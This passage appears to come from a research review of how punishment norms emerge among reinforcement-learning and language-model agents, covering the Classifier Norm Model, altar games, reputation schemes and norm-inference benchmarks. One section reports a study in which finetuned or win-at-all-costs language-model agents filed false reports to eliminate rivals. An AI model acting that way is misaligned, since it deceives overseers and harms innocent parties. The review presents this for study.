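L = −(1/M) · Σ [ z · log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

where M is the number of opportunities, c is the image, and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. Trained this way, the classifier would recommend punishment only in situations where agents punish at least half the time. Punishment is much rarer than that, so in practice the researchers drew 32 cases with punishment and 1,024 without, and gave both sets equal total weight.

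This changes the meaning of the threshold. With equal weights, the best possible output for a given situation reaches 0.5 exactly when agents punish in that situation at least as often as they do on average. If agents punish 5% of the time overall, a situation where they punish 5.5% of the time counts as a violation.

The penalty was twice the bonus in the main experiments, so an agent that ignores the verdict gains from firing only if more than two thirds of its targets count as violators. An agent that uses the verdict can avoid the penalty by firing only at targets that count as violators. The bonus also gives it a private reason to punish, which self-interested agents otherwise lack in Harvest and Cleanup.

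### The bandwagon effect

Suppose a group contains equal numbers of grey agents, which have recently been eating, and red agents, which have recently been planting red berries. Early in training, agents fire almost at random. By chance they punish grey agents at 55% of opportunities and red agents at 45%. (Real rates would be far lower, but the same reasoning applies to 5.5% and 4.5%.)

The classifiers learn outputs of about 0.55 for grey and 0.45 for red. The threshold turns this small difference into opposite incentives: firing at a grey agent now earns the full bonus, and firing at a red one incurs the full penalty. The agents therefore shift their fire towards grey agents. Say the rates become 70% and 20%:

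| | Grey agents punished | Red agents punished | Classifier output for grey | Classifier output for red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 55% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After agents respond to the bonus | 70% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The new punishments go into the public record and confirm the verdict. They also change the targets' incentives. At first, an agent that switched from eating to planting red berries would have reduced its risk of punishment by 10 percentage points per opportunity. Now the switch reduces it by 50 points, which is a much clearer signal to learn from. More berries may also grow as more agents plant, but the process doesn't depend on this.

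Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. If the rates had started reversed, at 45% for grey and 55% for red, the same steps would have led the group to punish planting.

The initial difference can come from selfish use of the beam, not only from chance. The researchers suspect that the earliest pattern may be as simple as firing at an agent that might compete for a visible berry, in which case a group's norm could grow out of selfish attacks.

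### Two games with more than one way to cooperate

The experiments used games in which agents have to agree on a goal, which Vinitsky and colleagues call the start-up problem, and get enough agents to work towards it, which they call the free-rider problem. Early in training, when few agents work, agents defect for fear of wasting their effort, but once most agents work, the motive becomes greed.

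In *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries, which grow at 384 sites. An agent can replant a site in another colour. At each step, an empty site grows a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its colour, so berries grow fastest when all sites have the same colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry, and the other half get 2 points for a green berry. Every agent gets 1 point for a berry of any other colour.

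The next table shows what this means if agents eat every berry as soon as it grows and all get equal shares of each colour.

| Sites | Berries per step | Points per berry, agents that prefer red | Points per berry, agents that prefer green | Group's points per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A third of each colour | 0.12 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| All blue | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| All red | 0.37 | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |
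| All green | 0.37 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 |

Any single colour is better for the group than an even mixture, but the agents disagree on which is best. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) used an earlier version of the game to separate the free-rider problem from the start-up problem. When all agents had the same taste but the berries started out in five colours, the population still failed to replant the berries in a single colour because of the free-rider problem. Comparing this population with one split into groups with competing tastes revealed the start-up problem.

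Planting hardly benefits the agent that does it. Suppose 200 sites are red, 92 are green, and 92 are blue, and an agent that prefers red replants one blue site in red. Berries grow slightly faster from then on, but the agent shares the gain with 15 others. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the change is worth only about 0.01 points to the agent.

Punishment can provide a much stronger and earlier reason to plant. A first hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50 steps. A second hit before the mark fades takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. If planting makes an agent one percentage point less likely to take a second hit, avoiding the point loss alone is worth 0.1 points on average, ten times as much as the extra berries.

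*Clean Up with Startup Problem* is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, and they don't grow at all if agents clean both equally. The agents therefore have to agree on which kind to clean.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and it can turn grey again when it eats. In an early version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents learned to keep recolouring berries just so that others wouldn't mistake them for free-riders, so the designers made agents less likely to turn grey in a field that was mostly one colour. In the Cleanup version, an agent can eat 20 apples in a row before it turns grey. These agents were learning to avoid looking like violators, which encourages useful work only as long as colour is a good guide to what an agent has done.

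### Better-aimed punishment

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups with the Classifier Norm Model in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in the Cleanup version, and compared them with groups of ordinary A3C learners. In Allelopathic Harvest, the groups with the model had more than half of their berry sites in a single colour on average. In the Cleanup version, they settled more clearly on one kind of pollution. They also had a higher collective return than the A3C groups in both games. Collective return includes what agents lost through punishment but leaves out the bonuses and penalties for punishing, so collecting bonuses can't by itself raise it.

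The new agents made about as many hits in total as ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest, and more in the Cleanup version, so less punishment does not explain why their groups did better. They differed in whom they hit. In Allelopathic Harvest, they punished both free-riders and agents that planted the second most common colour more heavily relative to agents that planted the most common colour. This gives an agent a reason to join the majority.

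Allelopathic Harvest provides clearer evidence that it matters which agents are punished, since returns rose while the amount of punishment stayed the same. In Cleanup, some of the improvement could come from the larger number of hits. The study had no control group that received a bonus for every hit, whatever the target had done, which would have separated the two explanations.

Most of the learning in Allelopathic Harvest happened in the first 100 million steps. After that, groups that had settled on a colour mostly stayed with it, although one group fell back entirely into free-riding. Results varied widely between groups, as we would expect if small early differences determine the norm.

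### Changing parts of the design

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the model matter by changing one part at a time in the Cleanup version and training ten groups for each change.

The collective return rose sharply at first and then fell quickly. The classifier never stops learning, and the researchers suggest two ways this could have caused the fall. Some agents may still hit cooperators by accident after most free-riding has stopped, and the classifier then learns to recommend hitting them. Alternatively, the classifier may forget that free-riding is a violation because it no longer receives any examples, which would let free-riding return.

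The relative threshold makes the first explanation more plausible. Suppose nearly everyone cleans, and agents accidentally hit those cleaning one kind of pollution in 1% of opportunities and those cleaning the other in 0.8%. The first rate is above average, so an unfrozen classifier would start to mark those cleaners for punishment. As long as the classifier can distinguish between situations, it will classify some as violations, even if all of them are harmless.

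Freezing the classifier solves this problem, but someone has to choose when. The researchers first ran the game without freezing and noted when the classifier's accuracy, averaged over cases with and without punishment, exceeded 90%. They then tried two stopping points in the Cleanup version. They also have in mind systems that never stop learning, which would need some other way to keep their norms stable.

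When each agent's classifier learned only from sanctions that agent had seen, groups did better than ordinary learners but worse than groups with the full public record. The researchers suggest that having less data makes the norm noisier and harder to learn.

In the example with rates of 55% and 45%, an agent that sees 20 opportunities of each kind has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting the order of the two rates wrong. With 200 of each, the chance is about 2%. If agents learn from separate small samples, about a quarter of them would receive bonuses for punishing the wrong behaviour. With a public record, they might all be wrong, but the group would still settle on one norm.

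The researchers also tested an equal bonus and penalty in this game, changing the bonus from 1 to 0.9 and the penalty from 2 to 0.9. The collective return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners. With these settings, an agent that defies its classifier to get an extra apple, worth 1 point, comes out 0.1 points ahead. With a penalty of 2, it would have lost a point. The method evidently doesn't depend on the two-to-one ratio, at least in this game.

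### A norm that suits nobody

Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. In the simplified calculation, once a group had switched completely from blue to red, half the agents would get double the reward and the others would get the same as before.

A blue norm can start the same way as any other. If agents happen to plant many blue berries early on and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to label blue planters as approved. The bonus depends only on what the group punishes, so the higher returns from red or green don't affect it.

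The blue norm is hard to leave. An agent that starts to plant red stands out by its colour and is a likely target for punishment. A partial change also makes the group worse off because mixed fields grow fewer berries. Under the growth rule, the group's return falls to 60% of its previous level by the time 40% of the sites are red, and it doesn't fully recover until 80% are. Freezing the classifier makes leaving even harder, because a frozen classifier can't learn to classify red planters as acceptable even if the agents stop punishing them.

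The blue norm is still much better than no norm. In the calculation, all-blue groups get 0.37 points per step and evenly mixed groups get 0.16. But the example shows that a group can agree on a norm and enforce it consistently even if the norm isn't a good one. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their model might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They see this as an advantage for modelling human societies, which have plenty of such norms, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to manage a shared resource with the model. In Harvest, for example, a group could learn to punish the agents that wait for apples to regrow.

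One remedy is to select norms by their results, as *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) does. Each group's norm is a table that specifies how much an agent in one role, such as farmer, rewards or punishes an agent in another, such as hunter. Agents have to follow the table and receive no bonus for doing so. The program makes small random changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff, after a small deduction for each rule. Yaman and colleagues note that, with the right table, sanctions can lead agents to adopt any behaviour. Selection by payoff steers their groups towards useful norms, and the Classifier Norm Model has no equivalent mechanism.

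### Two agents that punished everything

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Classifier Norm Model as a baseline for its own punishment method. One of its tests is the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid of 25 cells and get 1 point for every coin they collect. If an agent takes a coin of its partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. When one agent punishes the other, each loses 1.1 points.

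Both agents with the Classifier Norm Model ended up punishing everything the other did. They pursued only the bonus and never learned to collect coins, so their total return was very low. Agents that stand next to an apple forever to collect a restraint bonus fail in the same way.

However, a two-player game is a poor test of a group norm. Each agent contributes about 6% of the sanctions in the public record when there are 16 agents, but half when there are two, so in a two-player game an agent's classifier learns largely from that agent's own behaviour. If both agents punish most of the time, their classifiers learn that punishment is normal, and the agents receive a bonus for punishing even more, with no third agent to provide contrary evidence. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the personal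 understandings that develop between two regular partners from norms that also apply to strangers.

The small number of players doesn't fully explain the failure, because Tang and colleagues also tested games with 4 and 12 agents. In the 12-agent game, some agents could pick forbidden berries that permanently reduced the value of the common ones. The Classifier Norm Model was among the baselines that failed to stop them.

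The lack of a visible cue could explain more. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can only learn norms about behaviour that leaves a visible trace. Tang and colleagues don't mention any colours that show what an agent has recently done. If the classifier can't tell a thief from an honest collector, it gives roughly the same output for both. The bandwagon effect then applies to punishment in general, and the agents end up punishing either everything or nothing.

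It is also unclear how closely the baseline matched the original. Tang and colleagues cite Yaman and colleagues as its source, but agents in that study don't receive a bonus for punishing. Tang and colleagues also don't report the size of the bonus or whether they froze the classifier. Agents lost 1.1 points each time they punished, so the bonus presumably had to be larger than that, and therefore larger than the reward for a coin, to make constant punishment attractive. In Allelopathic Harvest, the bonus was 0.2 points, a fifth of the reward for the least valuable berry, and agents didn't directly lose points for firing.

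The experiment therefore shows that a bonus for punishing can distract agents from the game, but not that groups can't learn norms this way. LPOLA, another method in the same tests, also rewards agents for punishing, and its agents neglected the games' own rewards in all three larger games.

### Messages or penalties?

A more basic objection comes from the theory of appropriateness. Leibo, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and Köster, who also worked on the Classifier Norm Model, now argue along with other coauthors that sanctions are messages whose meaning people have to learn. In this theory, a sanction is social information that makes people who know about it less likely to act as the target did. It doesn't have to harm the target. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister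 never hears the remark.

Leibo and colleagues model people as something like large language models that continue patterns learned from their culture. They contrast this with theories in which sanctions work by changing payoffs, citing the study by Vinitsky and colleagues as an example. They object that such theories depend on numbers the modeller must choose with little guidance, and that small changes in these numbers can alter the results.

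This complaint applies to the Classifier Norm Model. Its designers chose the 10-point loss for a second hit, and they tried several bonus sizes before using 0.2 in one game and 1 in the other. The test with equal bonus and penalty suggests that the results are not very sensitive to their ratio, but it covers only one alternative.

In one respect, the model already treats sanctions as messages, because its agents learn from distant punishments that don't reduce their own reward. But they use this information only to decide whom to punish, and learn what to avoid by being punished themselves. An agent that sees others punish a free-rider learns to punish free-riders too, but may keep free-riding until another agent punishes it.

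The two views could be distinguished by an experiment with a beam that carries no penalty for the agent it hits. Agents with the Classifier Norm Model could still come to agree on whom to hit, because they would still receive the bonus, but their targets would have no reason to change their behaviour. According to the theory of appropriateness, both targets and onlookers would change their behaviour, provided they had learned that a hit means disapproval.

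The two views are also compatible. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), which studies agents that infer norms by observing experienced group members, treats sanctions both as evidence that a norm exists and as a reason to comply with it. Leibo and colleagues keep the bandwagon effect in their account. They expect norms to persist because sanctions encourage compliance and set a precedent for further sanctions. They also agree that norms need not be fair or efficient.

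Recent tests of language models show how hard it can be to learn from sanctions on others. In *NormGym*, a newcomer has 200 steps to infer the norm and must then complete tasks without breaking it. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, managed this in 55% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44%, and in 91% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm.

The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after the models broke it themselves, less after others broke it, and hardly at all when others complied. Human participants mostly reported that they had relied on watching others, either alone or in combination with learning from their own mistakes. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents come closer 173 times without a sanction, and gave up the belief only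 after it received a sanction itself.

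## How agents tell justified punishment from selfish attack

An agent that knocks a rival out of a berry patch may be enforcing a rule or removing competition for the food, and the action looks the same either way. If other agents watching can't tell which it was, they can't learn from punishments what to avoid, and an attacker can pass off a selfish attack as enforcement.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found this kind of abuse among language models. The agents competed for users, either as marketers on a social network or as rival chatbots. They could report each other for breaking the rules, and any report removed its target. Half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had finetuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which is related to reporting. These agents filed many false reports, and agents that followed the rules disappeared almost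 as fast as agents that broke them.

Agents need a legitimacy signal to tell justified punishment from selfish attack. In the poisonous-berry game, the signal was a mark on rule-breakers. In the Classifier Norm Model, it was a consensus that agents learned from public sanctions. Other researchers have tried a visible authority that agents can consult, or a reputation attached to each agent.

### An altar that displays the rule

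In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) made the rule visible to agents. They used a version of Allelopathic Harvest, where 16 agents with different tastes do best as a group if they all plant one colour. An "altar", a square of 3 × 3 cells in the middle of the map, shows the colour agents should plant, in this case red. An agent has to step on the altar to see the colour, and a memory slot then keeps it in view.

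As in the original game, an agent's colour shows whether it has recently planted red, planted another colour or not planted at all. A hit always costs the target 10 points. The shooter's reward depends on the condition:

| Condition | Is the rule visible? | Shooter's reward for hitting a red agent | Shooter's reward for hitting any other agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free sanctioning | There is no rule | 0 | 0 |
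| Hidden rule | No | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | Yes, on the altar | −10 | +10 |

The +10 is an enforcement reward of 20 minus a penalty of 10. Random firing therefore gains points on average whenever more than half of the targets are violators. If red, green, blue and colourless agents are equally common at the start of training, a random hit earns an average of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. Random firing loses points once most agents plant red, so agents have to choose targets more carefully as compliance improves.

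The agents learned with PPO. Those under free sanctioning never converged on one colour. By the end of training, more than 95% of the berries were red halfway through an episode in groups with a rule, whether hidden or visible. The altar groups reached this level sooner and had the highest collective return throughout training. This return includes berries and the penalties targets received, but excludes what shooters gained or lost by firing. In the hidden-rule groups, several agents still planted other colours or didn't plant at all.

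Wrongful hits became rarer in both conditions with a rule. Correct hits increased in the altar groups, while agents under the hidden rule gradually stopped punishing anyone, including the remaining free-riders. This fits the difference in compliance.

It isn't obvious why the altar helped. It always showed red and the rewards for punishing never changed, so agents could have learned the rule from the rewards alone. Perhaps the extra picture made it easier for the network to pick out the relevant colour. The improvement may also be partly due to chance, since Trivedi and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated the training.

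### An altar in an orchard that can run out

A later experiment avoids this problem because its rule keeps changing. *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024), a conference tutorial, describes an altar in a version of Harvest. Seven agents pick apples from six patches, which they can permanently exhaust. The patches form three zones, coloured red, blue and green, and only one zone is open for harvesting at a time.

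The program picks the open zone at random, with fuller zones more likely, and picks again when the number of apples there falls below a threshold. The altar shows the colour of the open zone. When all zones are low, it shows a yellow fire, which means nobody should harvest for now.

An agent that fires loses 10 points and removes its target for 25 steps. If the target was harvesting in a closed zone, the shooter also gains 20 points. This penalty and reward separate enforcement from robbery. In the 2017 version of Harvest, an agent could remove a restrained rival and take its apples without any penalty. Here the shooter would need to gain at least ten extra apples in those 25 steps to make up for the 10 points it lost.

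The altar agents had a significantly higher collective return and depleted the patches significantly less than agents under the same rule without an altar. They learned to visit the altar regularly, made more correct hits and made fewer wrongful ones. Hadfield and colleagues give no figures and don't say whether the return includes the rewards for punishing. If it does, some of the increase could come from those rewards. The lower depletion is better evidence than the higher return, since rewards for punishing can't directly affect the number of apples.

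Two agents could exploit the bounty by taking turns breaking the rule and shooting each other. The shooter earns 10 points for each violator it hits, and the target only loses 25 steps of eating, so the pair would gain overall if they lost fewer than ten apples per removal. Agents that learn separately may never discover this, but agents that can make agreements might.

In both altar games, the designers made the display match the rewards. If the altar had shown red while the rewards favoured hitting red agents, the agents would presumably have learned to punish whoever followed it. The altar guides the agents' behaviour because the rewards match it, and in a community of independent agents, someone other than the designers would have to provide those rewards.

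### The chieftain nobody follows

In *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), an agent has to find out whether an authority has any influence. The agent runs on the language model GPT-4 and joins a farming village with instructions to be a good citizen. Villagers can harvest five kinds of fruit, and at the start of each time step one or more chieftains announce which kind everyone should pick. The other villagers follow fixed rules and criticise those who pick the wrong fruit.

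In one experiment, a single chieftain asks for apples. The villagers ignore the request, pick another fruit and criticise anyone who picks apples. In another experiment, with several chieftains, all the villagers follow the same one.

Some of the newcomers had a *normative module*, which uses the language model to predict whether the community and each chieftain would criticise each possible action. The module then adjusts each chieftain's weight using the weighted majority algorithm, which cuts the weight, for example by half, each time the chieftain's verdict differs from the community's.

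When the village ignored its only chieftain, the newcomer with the module still picked apples if there was just one other villager, but almost stopped when there were five others. The newcomer without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism. When the village followed a chieftain, the newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the one without it often failed to settle on that fruit.

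The chieftain asks for apples in much the same words in both experiments, and only the villagers' response differs. A declaration therefore isn't enough to make a rule legitimate, so the agent has to check whether other members both follow the rule and punish those who don't.

The study measured which fruit the newcomer picked, not whom it criticised, so it shows that an agent can find the right authority to obey but not that the agent will punish fairly. Each setting also had only three trials.

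### Newcomers who have to infer the rule

Many groups have no altar or chieftain, so a newcomer has to infer the rule from how members behave. *NormGym* tests this in small simulated places, such as a café or a clothing shop, where 6 to 10 agents walk around and run errands. The newcomer might have to order at the counter and then leave. Agents can break the hidden norm, but a red X that everyone can see immediately appears on the violator.

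The 50 norms fall into four groups:

- Access norms limit where an agent may go, for instance by forbidding one of the exits.
- Procedure norms govern how or when it may move, for instance only on certain turns.
- Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue.
- Allocation norms settle who gets a seat or may use a door.

After the learning period, the newcomer must complete new errands using its final belief about the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm and takes this route fails every time. The table shows how often newcomers completed the whole errand without a violation, both in the place where they learned and in unfamiliar places. The last column gives the average share of goals they reached in the familiar place, regardless of violations.

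| Newcomer | Success, familiar place | Success, new place | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Reinforcement learner (better of two) | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
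| People (best attempt at each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The human figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because it counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, so there were about four attempts per norm. The models had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of familiar-place tests on queueing and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better at allocation, with 48% against 30%.

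The reinforcement learner did badly even after a million training steps on each norm, particularly in new places. Extra training raised a small language model's success rate on norms it hadn't trained on from zero to only 13.7%, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

In *NormGym*, the environment issues every sanction, and always correctly. A newcomer can therefore take each red X as a sign of a broken rule, which it couldn't do in Harvest, where a rival might fire out of greed. The low scores in *NormGym* show that inferring a rule is hard even when all punishment is justified.

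A newcomer may also mistake a habit for a rule. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small language model joined two others that answered exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. Otherwise they replied "No response." Newcomers given only a record of past discussions rarely learned the norm, but adding a normative module helped considerably.

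The researchers then gave the two established models personal habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm best generally copied the most habits. Limiting answers to 200 words and making the habits long-winded, such as opening with a sonnet, didn't make newcomers more selective. With the strongest model in the module, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half.

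*NormGym* reports a more encouraging result. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms on which the model had a perfect score, this time giving all the other agents an unrelated habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm, though the test was easier because it had already mastered these norms. An agent that confuses habits with rules might punish members who had done nothing wrong if it had a punishing beam.

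### Judging an act by its target

In a reputation system, agents use the target's reputation to judge whether punishment is justified. The standard model is a Prisoner's Dilemma between strangers, in which each player can give up a payoff c so that the other gains b. Every player has a public standing, good or bad, and the only way to punish is to refuse to help. After each meeting, a social norm determines the players' new standings.

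Under the norm called *stern judging*, there are four cases:

- An agent that helps a partner in good standing is in good standing afterwards.
- An agent that refuses a partner in good standing gets a bad standing, because the partner had done nothing to deserve it.
- An agent that refuses a partner in bad standing is in good standing afterwards, because the refusal counts as justified.
- An agent that helps a partner in bad standing gets a bad standing, because it has rewarded a wrongdoer.

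Other norms treat partners in bad standing differently:

| Act | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |
| Refuses a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |

Image scoring ignores the partner's standing, so an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat looks like a cheat itself. Chiva Gil (2026) explains in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that stern judging separates justified punishment from unjustified defection by taking the partner's standing into account.

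Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 5, the discount factor is 0.99, and everyone else helps only those in good standing. An agent that refuses a good partner saves 1 point now but loses 5 in the next meeting, worth 4.95 after discounting. An agent that refuses a bad partner saves 1 point and loses nothing later, so this punishment doesn't reduce the punisher's reward, whereas firing the fining beam does.

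Under stern judging, motives don't affect standing, so an agent that refuses to help a cheat out of stinginess has the same standing as one that refuses in order to deter cheating. This does little harm as long as the target deserved to be refused, but the norm depends on accurate standings. If an honest agent has a bad standing by mistake, the norm requires others to refuse to help it.

### A reward for treating a copy of oneself well

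Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, had ten Q-learning agents play this game, with a central judge that applied stern judging. Evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation at a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, but the learners mostly refused to help and did hardly better than under a norm that gives everyone a bad standing. Refusing everyone is also an equilibrium, because a good standing has no value if all agents ignore standing.

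The researchers then added an intrinsic reward:

R = (1 − w) · U + w · S

Here U is the payoff from the actual meeting and S is the payoff the agent would get from meeting a copy of itself. (The published formula puts the weight on U instead, but the text and results treat it as the weight on S.)

If an agent in good standing has a policy of helping good partners, it and its copy help each other, and S is 5 − 1 = 4. If it refuses them, S is 0. Helping a good partner lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in the actual meeting, so helping instead of refusing changes its immediate reward by −(1 − w) + 4w = 5w − 1. This is positive when w is above 0.2, and at w = 0.6 it is 2 points. The agent doesn't have to help partners in bad standing to get the reward, because its copy is in good standing too.

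But the learners see the labels "good" and "bad" only as 1 and 0, so an agent could equally well help only partners labelled bad. Under stern judging, its own label would then be bad, so it would help its copies and get the full self-play reward. With a weight of 0.6, the agents sometimes split into two camps, one helping partners labelled good and the other helping partners labelled bad, and cooperation stayed at or below 75%. If ten agents split evenly, each shares a camp with only four of its nine possible partners.

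To settle which label to favour, the researchers added "seeds", fixed agents that always help partners in good standing and refuse the rest. Without the intrinsic reward, about 20% of the population had to be seeds for the others to cooperate reliably. With a weight of 0.6, 5% was enough for at least 90% cooperation. (That share requires a population of at least 20.)

These results relied on the central judge. In another version, a randomly chosen agent judged each meeting and received no reward for doing so. The population then needed 50% seeds and a weight of 0.6 to reach 80% cooperation. About three quarters of the time, the agents settled on image scoring, which doesn't distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one.

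Chiva Gil has since shown that agents can learn to cooperate without the intrinsic reward. In a population of 500 Q-learners with a central judge, both stern judging and simple standing led to cooperation, while image scoring led to mutual refusal. Cooperation spread quickly once enough agents took standing into account, and stern judging required fewer such agents than simple standing did. Chiva Gil attributes the difference from earlier, less favorable findings to the learning algorithm and to what the agents observe. The 2021 failure therefore did not reflect a general limit on learning from reputation.

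### Agents that learn to rate their neighbours

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do without both the central judge and the ready-made norm. In their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), 400 agents sit on a grid and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Each agent has one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives, and it learns from

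r = r_env · (β + (1 − β) · P)

where r_env is its payoff from the game and β is a number between 0 and 1. A bad reputation thus reduces what an agent gains from its payoffs.

Suppose β is 0.5, mutual cooperation pays 1 and defecting against a cooperator pays 1.3. With four cooperating neighbours, a defector gets 5.2 and a cooperator gets 4. If their reputations are 0.1 and 0.75, the defector learns from a reward of 2.86 and the cooperator from 3.5, so cooperation becomes the better choice. When payoffs are negative, however, the formula penalises a good reputation. A cooperator surrounded by defectors learns from its full loss if its reputation is perfect, but from only half that loss if its reputation is zero.

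The rating policy learns from its effect on the neighbours. After they have adjusted their behaviour to the ratings, the agent compares what it earns with each of them to its average earnings. It also receives a penalty if its ratings differ from those that others give the same agent. A small penalty worked best. In the hardest game of this test, cooperation was lowest when agreement was given as much weight as reward.

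In a mild Prisoner's Dilemma, LR2 agents always cooperated, agents that could see reputations but whose rewards didn't depend on them cooperated 95% of the time, and agents without reputations never cooperated. In a harsher version, LR2 agents still cooperated 98% of the time, but cooperation fell to zero among agents that could only see reputations. Cooperators ended up with average ratings of around 0.75 or more, and defectors with less than 0.1. Cooperators also formed clusters on the grid, which protected them from defectors.

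These ratings separate cooperators from defectors, but not justified defection from selfish defection. An agent makes one choice for all four neighbours, so it can't refuse to cooperate with one defector without also refusing the other three. It can punish a single neighbour only by giving it a low rating, and in doing so it risks only a penalty for disagreeing with others. That penalty discourages an agent from rating unfairly alone, but it doesn't discourage several agents from giving the same unfair rating.

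### Where the resource can run out

Of the games with an altar, a chieftain, a hidden norm or reputations, only the altar version of Harvest has a resource that agents can exhaust. Under the original rules of Allelopathic Harvest, set out in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, the number of berry plants is fixed and their berries keep ripening. In Skymeadow, the newcomer hears only that the village does better if everyone picks the same fruit. The seats in *NormGym* are scarce but don't wear out, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has no resource at all.

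One of Ye and Steinhardt's games has a depletable resource, a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Between 4 and 20 agents fish there, and each sees what the others caught in earlier rounds. In this game, the agents finetuned on bad advice and insecure code mostly filed accurate reports, unlike in the markets for users. The researchers attribute this to the fact that overfishing harms everyone, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the rival who did it.

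A shared resource gives selfish agents some reason to punish fairly, but doesn't guarantee that they will, because removing a restrained rival also leaves them more fish. Agents told to win at all costs filed far more false reports about fishing than the finetuned agents did.

The most robust remedy across all three games was to score each agent's reliability and lower the score more steeply with each repeated false report. The best mechanism removed the same share of guilty agents as the simple one but half as many innocent ones. Scoring reliability gives accusers a reputation, much as stern judging does for those who refuse to help.

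Nobody has yet tested stern judging in Harvest, but a rough calculation suggests how it could work with the time-out beam. Suppose n agents share a steady supply of apples equally, and hitting an agent in good standing puts the shooter in bad standing. Removing one rival raises the shooter's share from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), a gain of 1/(n(n − 1)). If another agent then removes the shooter for the same length of time, the shooter loses its whole share, 1/n. The attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of this retaliation exceeds 1/(n − 1), which is 9% in a group of 12 and 25% in a group of five. The others would also have a selfish reason to hit the attacker, since removing it leaves more apples for them and doesn't damage their standing.

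An attacker that drives a rival out of a small territory would gain more than this, so deterring it would take a higher risk. The system would also need to identify which agents have overharvested, and eating an apple may be harmless or disastrous depending on how many are left nearby. Chiva Gil plans to study such games, including Cleanup, and expects them to need norms for judging whole sequences of actions in context.

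## Punishing without a bonus for the punisher

In the poisonous-berry game, the Classifier Norm Model and the altar games, agents earned a reward for hitting violators. Tang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that punishing directly benefits the punisher. In their own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), an agent receives no such reward and loses points whenever it punishes. A built-in formula determines when and how severely the agent punishes.

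### Finding the acts that do harm

Each agent has a *defection predictor*, a neural network that estimates which acts by another agent would hurt it most. Its inputs are what the agent sees and what the rest of the group is doing. For each action a that the other agent could take, it outputs a probability σ(a). Training maximises

J = E[ −r + β · H(σ) ]

r is the agent's own extrinsic reward on that step, H(σ) is the entropy, which is highest when all actions have equal probability, and β is the entropy's weight. The reward term shifts probability towards harmful actions, while the entropy term stops the network from putting all the probability on one action. In the ideal solution, σ(a) is proportional to exp(−r(a)/β), where r(a) is the reward the agent can expect if the other takes action a.

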